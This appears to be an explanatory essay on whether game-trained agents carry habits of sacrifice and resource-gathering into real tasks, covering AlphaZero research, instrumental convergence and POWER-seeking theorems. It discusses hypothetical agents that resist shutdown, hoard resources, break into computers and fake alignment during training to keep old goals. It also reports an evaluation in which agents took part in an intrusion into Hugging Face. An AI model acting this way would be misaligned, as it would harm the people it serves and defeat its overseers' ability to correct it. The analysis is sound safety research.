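# Do agents trained on games carry over their habits of sacrifice and material gain to real tasks?

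## What a game teaches an agent about material and sacrifice

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward next time. Researchers have long favoured games for training agents because the rules are clear and the result is easy to score. Agents trained this way now play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any human.

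Agents trained on games learn to gather material and to sacrifice it. Material means the pieces a player holds in chess and, by extension, any stock of resources useful for reaching a goal. To sacrifice material is to give it up on purpose because doing so improves the expected outcome.

The habits of sacrificing and gaining material do no harm inside a game, because lost pieces return for the next game and the opponent expects someone to try to beat them. In most work outside games, losses last and relationships continue. A firm that wins a contract still needs the money, staff and goodwill it started with, and it will deal with the same customers and suppliers again. Researchers disagree about what happens when developers take an agent that learned to win games and train it further for real tasks. Some expect the old habits to persist. Others think that pursuing almost any goal produces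 the same habits, even without training on games. A third group expects skills to carry over but not habits. All of these views rely on some account of what a game does to an agent, and chess offers a well-documented one.

### A reward that comes only at the end

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes the basic loop. The agent takes an action, which changes the state of the environment (here, the board), and the environment returns a positive, negative or zero reward. Training changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each state, to increase the total reward.

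Chess and Go are zero-sum games, meaning that one side's gain is the other side's loss. If a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the two players' scores always add up to zero. If a win scores 1 and a loss 0, the scores add up to one and the game is called "constant-sum", but this doesn't change how anyone should play. Many games are not zero-sum. In a negotiation game such as Diplomacy, players can do well by finding deals that help both sides.

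An agent trained on chess usually receives a terminal reward, which comes only when the game ends. Every earlier move earns zero, even one that captures the enemy queen or loses the agent's own.

How, then, does an agent learn anything about move twelve? It builds a value function, a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given state. The standard equation for it, due to the mathematician Richard Bellman, is

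V(s) = R + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′)

Here V(s) is the value of the present state, R is the reward for the next step, P(s′) is the probability of landing in each possible next state s′, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards further in the future. For chess, Plaat sets γ to 1, and R is zero until the end of the game. The value of a position is then the expected final score, so winning a rook can raise it only by making victory more likely.

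An agent also needs someone to play against. In self-play it plays copies of itself, so the opposition improves at the same pace as the learner. AlphaZero, a program from the laboratory DeepMind, learned chess entirely in this way. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started with a neural network whose settings were random and gave it nothing about chess except the rules. For any position the network produces two things: a list **p** of probabilities over possible moves, and a single number v, its estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses both to explore how play might continue, and returns an improved set of move probabilities, **π**. When the game ends, its result z is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this quantity small:

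l = (z − v)² − **π**·log **p** + c‖θ‖²

None of the three terms refers to pieces. The first grows when the estimate of the result was wrong. The second pulls the network's immediate move preferences toward the moves the search favoured, and the third keeps the parameters from growing too large.

Older chess programs worked quite differently. Stockfish, the champion program that Silver and colleagues used as an opponent, scored positions with a weighted sum of features chosen by people, including point values for material. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. Its network must therefore have contained something that served the same purpose as those point values, because a player that gives away queens for nothing would lose games.

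### Where piece values come from

Chess beginners learn that a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) estimates these values from AlphaZero's own games.

They took 10,000 games that AlphaZero had played against itself at about one second per move. For a position s they counted how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the side to move had than its opponent, and put those differences, together with a constant, into a list d. They then tried to predict the result of the game from that list alone, with the formula

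g(s) = tanh(w·d)

The function tanh maps any number into the range between −1 and 1, the range of possible results. The weights w represent how much each kind of piece counts. The researchers chose the weights that minimized the average of (z − g(s))², then divided every weight by the weight of a pawn. This gave values of 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen.

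These values are very close to the ones humans had settled on over the centuries, but Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating them as a gold standard. AlphaZero's games run longer than human games and do not cover the same variety of positions, and a piece's worth also changes with the position and the stage of the game. The values are best read as averages of how much each piece adds to the chance of winning.

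Piece values also depend on the rules of the game. The same team trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine altered versions of chess. In a version where pawns may also step sideways, a queen was worth only 5.92 pawns and a knight 1.8. Where pawns may advance two squares from anywhere on the board, the queen was worth 7.12. The queen's moves were the same as in ordinary chess, but the pawns had become more useful, so every other piece was worth fewer of them. An agent that kept its piece values from ordinary chess would misjudge exchanges in either variant.

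In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied when the network learns all this. They saved copies of the network at intervals over a million training steps and fitted a similar formula to each copy, this time predicting the network's own estimate v from scores for familiar chess concepts such as material, king safety, mobility and threats. The network learned the importance of material largely between steps 10,000 and 30,000. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter around step 32,000 and later. The weights of the individual pieces settled near the conventional values after 128,000 steps. Because such a fit finds only correlations, it shows that a material count predicts the network's estimate at a certain stage, but not that the network computes such a count and acts on it.

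A second line of evidence comes from Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, who looked at random samples of 100 games between earlier and later copies before he had seen the measurements. The copy from step 16,000 had a crude sense of material and lost pieces in bad exchanges. The copy from step 32,000 had a solid grasp of material but tended to underestimate the attacks and long-term sacrifices of the copy from step 64,000. By step 128,000 the network was much better at telling sound sacrifices from unsound ones, and it sometimes took the material its predecessor offered, defended, and won with the extra pieces. The network first learned to gain material, then corrected that habit by learning when to sacrifice.

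### A queen for a knight and a bishop

DeepMind (2018) observed that AlphaZero seemed to value material less than modern chess theory does, and would give it up early for gains that came much later. This is consistent with a fitted value of 9.5 for a queen, because the fitted values are averages over many positions, from a formula that includes only piece counts, whereas a sacrifice is a decision in one position where other factors also matter. McGrath and colleagues also found that after about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's measure of material imbalance became harder to predict from the network's later layers, which suggests that the mature network was handling material differently from Stockfish.

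In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero's play that they could teach to grandmasters. In one position, White can develop a bishop to e3 on the ninth move, and a grandmaster in the study chose to do so. AlphaZero instead puts the bishop on g5, provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then drops back to e3. This looks like a waste of time, because the bishop ends up on the same square and Black has gained a free pawn move.

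One line that AlphaZero's search examined illustrates the point. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures the pawn left there. Black's other knight moves to g4, uncovering an attack on the queen by the bishop behind it. White captures the knight with a pawn, lets the bishop take the queen, and then takes the bishop.

At average piece values, White has given up 9.5 and received 3.05 + 3.33 = 6.38. Counting the pawn the queen took on d4, White is still a little over two pawns down. In return, the black king is more exposed, because its pawn is on h6 instead of h7. White keeps bringing out pieces, and Schut and colleagues judge White's position to be better. They also examined the same queen sacrifice with the bishop going straight to e3, which leaves the black pawn on h7, and that difference is enough to make White's position losing.

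The example therefore shows a judgement that depends closely on the position, not a general tendency to give up queens. It is also a single example, which the researchers picked for its interest, and it comes from AlphaZero's calculations rather than from a game that was played. In the continuation AlphaZero rated best for both sides, Black plays differently and the queens stay on the board.

Other agents sacrifice much more freely. *Supervised and Reinforcement Learning from Observations in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2022) describes an agent for a chess variant in which players cannot see the enemy pieces and have to probe the board to find them. The agent played aggressively and at times recklessly. It gave up pieces, sometimes the queen very early on, to strip the defenders from around the enemy king and then threaten it from squares where the opponent had not looked. One game ended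 when an undetected knight captured the king. The paper notes that this would not work well in ordinary chess, where the opponent can see the knight coming. The description rests on a handful of games, but like the altered piece values, it suggests that how freely an agent sacrifices depends on the rules it trained under, and that the same habit can lose games even in a closely related variant.

Tomašev and colleagues also tried a variant in which players may capture their own pieces. AlphaZero did so in 52.5% of its games. It usually captured a pawn (86.9% of self-captures), and usually for a purpose, such as opening a line for an attack. The oddest sacrifices were the self-captures, about 1% of the total, that removed its own queen, mostly for no reason, in positions it was already winning. The researchers attribute this to training that gave it no incentive to win quickly. It also had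 no incentive to keep its queen once the win was safe, because its terminal reward depended only on the result.

### When the leftovers count

Suppose a chess agent wins with probability 0.55 if it keeps its queen and 0.70 if it gives the queen up. If we ignore draws and count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the agent should give up the queen because that raises its expected score from 0.55 to 0.70.

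Suppose the assets that remain at the end are also worth something, say 0.3 of a win, whatever the result. Keeping the queen then brings 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85, while giving it up still brings 0.70. Keeping the queen is now the better choice, although the position and the agent's estimates of its chances haven't changed.

More generally, if the asset is worth a, giving it up is better only when it raises the probability of winning by more than a. In the example the gain is 0.15, so keeping the queen becomes the better choice once a exceeds 0.15. In a pure game a is always zero, so any gain is enough, and it would be correct to sacrifice the queen for an extra tenth of a percentage point. It also matters whether the asset keeps its value after a loss. If the queen is worth 0.3 only to a winner, keeping it has an expected value of 0.55 × 1.3 = 0.715, against 0.70 for giving it up, so the two choices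 are almost equal.

An agent that trains only on terminal rewards never meets a case in which a is above zero, so the material it has left at the end never affects its reward. Suppose one such agent has learned to sacrifice whatever raises its chance of winning, while another has learned to weigh everything its reward covers, which so far has been only winning. Both make the same moves in every game, so we can't tell them apart by watching them play. Their behavior differs only on a task in which what is left over matters.

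In a zero-sum game, a move that lowers the opponent's payoff by 0.2 by definition raises the player's by 0.2, so training doesn't penalize a rule like "prefer whatever hurts the opponent". Between a buyer and a supplier, an option that lowers the supplier's payoff by 0.2 may bring the buyer nothing, and may well hurt the buyer if the supplier remembers it.

### Habits that could carry over, and the skill beneath them

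The phrase "habits of sacrifice and material gain" therefore covers several habits, and finding one of them in an experiment does not establish the others. An agent that does the purchasing for a hospital, for example, has a budget, a storeroom and a set of suppliers.

A game-trained agent working for a hospital might hoard stock, funds and access rights well past what the hospital needs, because more material usually meant better chances in its games. Some agents in simple maze games have similarly kept collecting keys they had no use for. Schut and colleagues distinguish the terminal goal of a chess plan, which is always the best possible result, from the instrumental goals that serve it, such as winning a particular piece. An agent that hoards is still pursuing an instrumental goal that no longer serves the result it once did.

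The agent might instead spend too freely. To raise its chance of meeting this month's target from 97% to 98%, it might empty the budget and use up a supplier's favour that took years to earn. The worked example shows this habit, and the pointless capture of AlphaZero's own queen is about as clear an example as chess can offer of indifference to what is left over. Because this habit is the opposite of hoarding, it is hard to predict what a game-trained agent will do. In chess, both habits come from the same way of valuing material, which is to keep it while it helps to win and give it up when something else helps more. It is not obvious from chess which habit would appear in a storeroom.

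The agent might also treat other people's losses as its own gains, and hold out for a contract that leaves the supplier worse off even when the hospital gains nothing. An agent could have this habit no matter how thrifty it is with resources.

A skill is the ability to carry out an action well, whereas a disposition is a stable tendency to choose one kind of action over another. AlphaZero's skill includes following an exchange many moves ahead and estimating fairly accurately how the game will end. A purchasing agent with this kind of foresight but none of the three habits would be better at looking after the hospital's money, because it would foresee the cost of an empty storeroom.

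The worked example suggests that evaluators can distinguish the two by telling the agent what the leftovers are worth and varying the figure. A skilled agent with no habit either way gives up the asset while a is below 0.15 and keeps it from there on. A free spender switches late or never. A hoarder keeps the asset even when a is zero and doing so plainly lowers the agent's chances. An agent that mistakes 0.55 for 0.75 has misjudged the position, which shows a lack of skill and is no evidence of a habit. The test only works if the agent has been told that leftovers matter. If neither the instructions nor the reward indicates this, even an agent without any habit will spend them, and the fault lies with whoever set the task.

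Nobody could run this test on AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues describe its network as ending in 4,672 numbers, each representing a way of moving a piece on a chessboard, so it cannot place an order or write to a supplier. Silver and colleagues also trained a separate network for each game, and Plaat notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

A habit learned in a game can carry over to a real task only if some part of the trained network is used for both. Developers can copy all or part of a trained network into a new one and retrain it, which is called transfer learning, or they can train one network on several related tasks at once. The most common form of transfer learning is fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on new data or for a new reward. Language models, some of which now learn partly through self-play, are the obvious candidates for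 carrying habits over, because the same parameters produce a chess move in one conversation and a purchase order in the next.

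## The view that habits learned in games persist

The oldest version of this view comes from Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He gave a talk about machines that learn in late 1959, and *Science* published it early the next year as "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". Later writers have given other reasons for expecting habits learned in games to persist, and these apply more directly to agents that developers retrain after the games.

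### A nominal victory

*Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) recounts that Wiener's 1960 essay described machines that learn to play games and then imagined one in charge of the button in a nuclear war. Wiener thought such a machine would follow the rules of its game and probably do anything to win, even if humanity did not survive. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes him calling this outcome "a nominal victory on points".

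Wiener's books use the example of a real checkers program, written by Arthur Samuel of IBM, that learned from its own games. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener describes how a machine of this general kind could learn. It scores each legal move using a weighted combination of features such as the number of pieces, their mobility and the squares they command. Now and then it stops playing and reviews its records to find which weights go with winning. It might, for instance, change the weights for command, mobility and number of pieces from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2, which halves the weight on material. After 10 to 20 hours of operation, Samuel's program could beat him fairly consistently, though he learned to beat it again after some more study.

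In a chapter that he added to *Cybernetics* in 1961, Wiener argued that a learning machine needs experience, and that the only experience of nuclear war that isn't an immediate catastrophe is a war game. The people who score the game must therefore value the same outcomes that they would value in a war. If they leave their own side's survival out of the definition of victory, the machine will pursue victory even by exterminating that side. In the terms of the earlier chess example, a surviving city has a value of a = 0 in such a game, so even a tiny rise in the chance of winning is reason enough to give the city up.

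Wiener concluded that the machine's users must work out what they mean by winning before they hand anything over. He expected this to be hard, because people normally pursue a wish in stages and turn back when an intermediate result looks wrong. They can't do that with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He wrote that he would not like to ride in the first self-steering car without a handle for taking over if it headed for a tree.

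He also had little faith in safety devices, which protect only against dangers that someone has already recognized. Switching the machine off works only if its users know when the danger point has come, and he saw no guarantee that they would know this with a machine that was faster than they were and could beat its own maker.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he wrote that a machine has no will, and that any "intentions" it seems to have are its programmer's intentions or follow from them. This may well be right, but it doesn't remove the danger, because the war machine does its damage by carrying out its instructions exactly. Wiener also pointed out that Samuel can't have foreseen all of his program's new habits, or he could have beaten it easily.

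Wiener's warning does not establish that habits persist through further training, however. His machine keeps the values of the game because nobody changes them. He gives no reason to think those values would remain if its users took his advice and, after the war games, trained it further with a score that counts surviving cities.

### Goals inside the network

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann offer a possible reason why habits learned in games might persist in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They say that a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. PlaNet, an agent from 2018, illustrates how this might work. It has separate parts to estimate the present state, predict what each action would lead to, and predict the reward. It simulates many sequences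 of actions and refines its plan towards those with the highest predicted reward.

PlaNet predicts reward itself, so if it has learned to predict it from something that merely accompanied reward in training, it will plan for that thing. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal in new situations even though that goal coincided with the intended one only during training. The maze agents that kept collecting useless keys are an example. Ngo and colleagues add that greater skill can make the problem worse, because an agent that gets better at predicting consequences but is still wrong about what is rewarding gets better at reaching the wrong goal.

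Most networks have no separate part identifiable as the goal. They might still represent outcomes and plans in their weights, but Ngo and colleagues call the extent of this an open question. Their argument depends on such representations becoming much more common, which they expect because planning is an efficient way to handle long tasks.

Ngo and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that, other things being equal, a network is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. The correlation needn't be perfect, since the network could learn a goal along with a few narrow exceptions. Many real tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce acquiring them until it became a goal in its own right. Ngo and colleagues are writing about language models and their successors, not chess programs, but chess fits the rule well. In AlphaZero's games, an extra rook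 correlated with winning so consistently that a simple formula could recover the rook's value.

### What reward does to a network

In the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner, a researcher who writes as TurnTrout, disputes the common view that an agent trained on a reward comes to want that reward. He says he believed this while writing a doctorate on reinforcement learning, but now thinks it misdescribes the training process.

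In Turner's account, when an agent's action is followed by a reward, the learning algorithm identifies which of the network's internal computations led to the action and makes them more likely to run in similar situations. He writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The computations for recognizing trash, picking it up and carrying it get stronger. A plan to press the button doesn't, because it had no part in the robot's success. Reward also strengthens whatever reliably accompanies success. If the object that the agent must reach is the only red thing in its training environment, training selects for reaching red things just as strongly as for earning reward.

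A win at chess would then strengthen the computations that produced the winning moves, whether those moves captured a rook or gave up a queen. Nothing in the process marks these computations as suitable only for tasks where what is left at the end doesn't count. When developers later change the reward, they start to strengthen and weaken computations already built by the games, rather than swapping one goal for another. Turner also suspects that networks learn most easily by extending what they have already learned. Someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals in general. By the same reasoning, a game-trained agent might learn to treat purchasing as another kind of contest.

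Turner limited his claim to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without a model of the environment. AlphaZero instead searches ahead, guided by a network's evaluations. Turner says in a note that he wouldn't expect this kind of search to produce an agent that pursues reward either, though he thinks it may depend on how much of the computation is search.

In 2025 he added a concession that matters more here. Language models learn from huge amounts of text before any reinforcement learning, so they can already have thoughts about reward, and training on human feedback may well reinforce those thoughts. An agent that did pursue reward would be a problem for the view that habits persist, because it would drop its game habits as soon as they stopped earning reward.

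In a later essay, TurnTrout applies the same reasoning to power, in which he includes money and computing capacity. He argues that developers want agents that finish tasks reliably and that many tasks involve gaining power, so training keeps reinforcing the computations that gain it. Those computations may then lead the AI to seek power for itself as well as for the user. His milder examples are an agent that reserves extra computing capacity "just in case" and one that negotiates so aggressively that it damages relationships. They closely resemble the hospital agents that hoard stock and squeeze suppliers. In his shorter version, TurnTrout claims only "a decent chance" of this result.

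The commenter gwern objected that this is nothing new, since a sensible agent keeps some spare capacity for the same reason that people buy insurance, and needs no special training history to do so. Steve Omohundro's imagined chess robot, for example, gathers resources because they help it play. According to a paraphrase in the discussion of *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, Turner replied that the computations he has in mind seek power without serving any wider plan. Another reader compared this to having only a hammer, because seeking power has worked so often that the agent does too much of it. The difference matters in practice when an agent knows that spare capacity will be worthless, since an agent that was keeping it as insurance should then stop, while one with Turner's habit would carry on.

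### What an opponent adds

Turner's examples involve errands, whereas a zero-sum game also has an opponent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that evolution plausibly selected for aggression, risk-seeking and spite in humans, and suggests that training in competitive settings could do the same in AI systems. It treats these traits as largely independent of the system's assigned goal. If that is right, developers could change an agent's goal from winning to stocking a hospital and still have an aggressive agent.

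The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as a desire to frustrate other people's preferences as an end in itself. The report suggests that training might select for spite because a credible threat to retaliate is useful, or because in some environments harming others is a direct proxy for scoring well. A zero-sum game is the clearest example. But the Center also says that it is very unclear how training environments would shape the goals of an AI whose alignment had failed.

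### The argument in four premises

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) raises the question about current systems. In the summer of 2026, during a capability evaluation at OpenAI, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use widely. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't establish how the agents acquired their behavior. It asks what happens when agents from an environment that rewards task performance move to one that also rewards appropriate conduct. Someone who expects game habits to survive such a move is relying on four premises:

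1. Training rewards the habit.
2. The network stores the habit in a general form.
3. Later training does not remove it.
4. The new task triggers it.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who gives each one an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together only about a 41% chance.

Training rewards gaining material, since material and winning usually go together. It is less clear that training rewards sacrifice. An agent that gave up queens at random would lose, and by Ngo and colleagues' rule of thumb a network should learn to favor having more pieces. But a terminal reward does penalize caring about what material is left at the end. In the earlier example, the player who kept the queen for its own sake won 55% of the time instead of 70%. So the premise holds for sacrifice if training turns indifference to leftover material into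 a standing rule. A sceptic can answer that games also penalize every unsound sacrifice, so training may be rewarding accurate calculation, which is a skill rather than a habit.

The network would then have to store this rule in a form that isn't specific to chess. A rule about giving up a bishop when the enemy king lacks defenders can't be applied in a storeroom, but "whatever remains once the target is met is worth nothing" applies almost anywhere. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a network may learn the broader version because a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler to represent, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They cite InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French too. Turner himself gives a reason to doubt that the broader version will form. When an agent trains on a broad mix of tasks, each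 task reinforces its own structures only in a narrow context, so a rule learned in chess may apply only to chess.

Later training won't weaken a habit that never lowers the agent's reward. Suppose developers reward a purchasing agent each month for meeting its targets. The agent uses up a supplier's goodwill and the supplier leaves a year later, but the agent's reward never falls. A habit of sacrifice could easily survive this way, because the harm often comes late and falls on things that nobody measures. Even when training corrects a habit, the correction may come too late. Ngo and colleagues mention an agent that chopped down all the trees around it before it learned to leave some to regrow.

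They also describe how a goal can survive a reward that does penalize it. An agent that thinks only about the next step acts on its old goal, loses reward, and changes. An agent that plans far ahead and understands that it is in training can behave as the new reward requires, avoid being changed, and return to its old goal afterwards. A habit of sacrifice would persist this way only if the agent had a long-term goal worth hiding and spent freely as a means to it, rather than by reflex.

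One reply is that developers can count leftover assets toward the reward. Each wasteful sacrifice would then reduce the agent's reward, and ordinary training should weaken the habit. Experiments could test this, such as those that train agents in mazes in two stages.

A habit that persists also needs a trigger in the new task. For sacrifice, the task would probably have to resemble a contest, with a target that counts as winning, a deadline that ends the episode, and resources the agent can give up. Meeting a sales quota by the end of the month fits this description, unlike proofreading a report. But real work also contains cues absent from chess, such as a written instruction to keep a reserve, and an agent may learn that different rules apply when it sees them.

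## The view that the danger lies in pursuing any goal

An agent might gather resources without having learned to do so in a game, because it works out that they would help with its present task. In that case, no habit has to carry over from games to real tasks. The agent needs only a goal, some understanding of what its actions lead to, and enough freedom to act on that understanding.

The best-known version of this argument also involves chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot could do harm unless its designers were very careful. He described the robot more fully in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). Its only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, and to permanently stop any roboticist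 who keeps trying. It also has a reason to break into computers, because more computing power would improve its play, and to rob banks, because money would buy chess books and tutors. Like Wiener's war machine, the robot is dangerous because its goal leaves out things that people care about.

Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects a system to act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. He later reduced the part about shutdown to a single sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general idea its usual form, the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that many different final goals favour the same means, such as resources and survival.

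### Measuring power

Alex Turner, whose later essays trace power-seeking to habits that training builds up, had earlier worked out some of the mathematics of this other view. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their formal measure, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, is

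POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state, and R is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state. V\* is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from s onward by acting perfectly for R. E is an average over many possible reward functions, because the aim is to measure how well placed the agent is when its goal is unspecified. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward just for being in s. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ, the discount factor, approaches 1.

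Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, and its POWER is 0.5, the average of a single random draw. An agent that can choose between two states, and stay in whichever is better, has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Its POWER rises to 0.9 with nine states to choose from and 0.99 with ninety-nine. On this measure, an agent gains much more from its first few options than from adding more when it already has many.

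Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, keeping options open is the best policy for most reward functions. For example, suppose an agent can end up switched off, in room A or in room B, and these outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being switched off is worth 3 in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward does better by staying on and going to the room worth 3. With a hundred rooms and a different reward for each outcome, being switched off would be best in only one out of every 101 orders.

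The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stops in a single final state, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's real scoring.

These theorems apply to optimal policies, and trained networks are rarely optimal. They assume a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. They also require one set of options to contain a copy of another, a condition that can fail when the environment has irregular randomness. "Most" refers to a count of possible reward functions, but developers choose a reward function on purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits but expect their main conclusions to hold more widely.

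They also conjecture that agents which care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They didn't prove this, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

### When one side's gain is the other's loss

Jacob Stavrianos, with Turner as his mentor, took up that question for games with several players. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, he defines a player's POWER as the best expected reward the player could get by changing only their own action, averaged over the goals the player might have. His theorem is that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to a fixed total c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

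For example, suppose an attacker chooses one of two gates to enter and a defender chooses one to guard. The attacker scores 1 if the chosen gate is unguarded, and otherwise the defender scores 1, so c = 1. Each cell gives the attacker's score first.

| | Defender guards north | Defender guards south |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker goes north | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Attacker goes south | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Suppose the attacker always goes north and the defender always guards south. The attacker wins every time and has a POWER of 1. But the defender also has a POWER of 1, because it would win every time if it switched to the north gate. The total is 2, which is more than c, because the defender is missing an obvious chance to win.

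Now suppose the defender picks a gate by tossing a coin, while the attacker goes north 70% of the time. The attacker's POWER is 0.5, because neither gate is better than the other. The defender's is 0.7, because guarding north would stop 70% of the attacks. If the attacker switches to tossing a coin too, the attacker's POWER stays the same, but the defender's falls to 0.5 because the defender can no longer profit from the attacker's mistake of favoring north. The total falls from 1.2 to 1.

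When both sides play well, their total POWER can't grow, so one player can gain POWER only if the other loses it. Suppose the attacker blocks the road to the south gate, so that the defender can guard only the north. The attacker then goes south and always wins. The attacker's POWER rises from 0.5 to 1, and the defender's falls from 0.5 to 0. In a zero-sum game, therefore, taking away an opponent's options is as good as gaining something of one's own. This follows from the rules of the game, whatever the player's habits.

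The result is different if the two are colleagues who each score 1 if they meet at the same gate. If both go north, each has a POWER of 1. Blocking a colleague's road to the south gains nothing, and if the north gate later jams, the blocked road keeps them from meeting at the south gate.

Stavrianos suspects that when all players have identical rewards, each has as much POWER as possible. The example supports this only if the colleagues coordinate. If each chooses a gate by tossing a coin, each has a POWER of 0.5, and neither can raise it alone. Each limits the other's power by being unpredictable, and they can fix this by agreeing on a gate.

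Most work falls between the two cases. A hospital and its supplier have opposed interests over the price of a delivery, but both lose if the supplier goes bankrupt. An agent that works out its interests anew for each task should bargain over the price but stop well before it ruins the supplier. If a game-trained agent pressed its suppliers even when it knew that this brought the hospital nothing, a habit from the games would explain this better than instrumental convergence.

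### Sacrifice and the last move

The usual explanation for why an agent that gathers resources would also sacrifice them is that options are valuable only while there is time to use them. A chess player who can force checkmate in two moves doesn't need a rook that plays no part in it, and may as well give it up.

Suppose an asset brings a benefit b at every later step, and giving it up now brings a one-off gain g. With n steps left and no discounting, the agent should give up the asset if g is greater than nb. On the last step n is zero, so any gain is enough. If the task never ends and the agent has a discount factor γ, the asset's future benefits add up to bγ/(1 − γ), which is 9b when γ is 0.9 and 99b when γ is 0.99. An agent that gives more weight to the future therefore needs a larger gain to justify giving up the asset.

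However, only some sacrifices are made because the game is about to end. In the line that AlphaZero examined, White gives up the queen in the opening, with most of the game still to come, to get a position with better prospects. Assets also still have value near the end if the final score counts them, as in the earlier example of a queen worth 0.3 of a win.

Omohundro's chess robot aims to win as many games as possible, so although each game ends, the series has no natural end. The robot can give up its queen whenever that helps, because it gets a new one in the next game. It can't give up its computer or electricity supply as freely, because it needs them to keep playing. The same goal would therefore make it free with its pieces and very careful with everything outside the board.

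Turner and colleagues give a gentler example, in which a robot is in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase is irreversible, so it removes options, and their theorems suggest that most reward functions favour leaving it alone at first. So in an open-ended task, an agent that keeps its options open can end up protecting things that nobody thought to include in the reward.

Pursuing a goal can also lead an agent to take risks. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models choices as a finite tree whose branches each end in a final outcome, whereas Turner and colleagues let their agents carry on forever. He shows that an agent will accept some loss or danger to reach a position that improves its prospects. Suppose a purchasing agent expects a result worth 0.5 with its present budget and 0.6 with a larger one, but requesting the larger budget carries a probability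 p of losing everything. It should make the request if 0.6(1 − p) is greater than 0.5, that is, if p is below one in six. The agent would then be making a sacrifice to gain resources rather than to finish a game.

An agent's task in a hospital may end even though the hospital keeps running. Suppose developers reward an agent only for meeting this month's target, and its work ends with the month. On the last day, it has the same reason to spend the whole budget as a chess player has to sacrifice a rook that isn't needed for checkmate, even if it has never played chess. Researchers who find a game-trained agent overspending would therefore need to give the same task to a similar agent without the game training. If both overspend equally, the cause is the way the task ends, not a habit from the games.

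### A planner that knows only chess moves

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 post by the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, criticizes Omohundro's view. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of possibilities that its designers gave it to search. Stealing a computer is not in that set, so the program can't choose it.

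In the discussion under *Against Instrumental Convergence*, a writer on an online forum similarly argued that a program that plans only over chess moves can imagine winning and search for ways to win without ever trying to drug its opponent. Someone replied that such a program would show instrumental convergence inside chess, by repeatedly carrying out subplans that are useful in many other plans. That fairly describes how AlphaZero treats material. The first writer agreed that this might happen but thought it harmless, and said the problem wouldn't be very interesting if it were so easy to contain.

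The writer also considered how training would affect a program like AlphaZero. Suppose a random change made it try to obtain more computing power. It trains by playing a simulated game against versions of itself, and such attempts don't help it win, so the changed version would probably lose and disappear. By the same reasoning, training would produce resistance to shutdown if the program could be shut down during training and was penalized when that happened. Another participant answered that nobody can guarantee that a training environment excludes such situations.

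Both critics accept that their objection has limits. The forum writer says that restricting the planner is not a very reliable safety measure in the real world. The Utrecht post says that a program with a wider range of actions could well find the tactics Omohundro describes, and that nobody should be surprised if an armed military drone that is taught chess kills its opponent.

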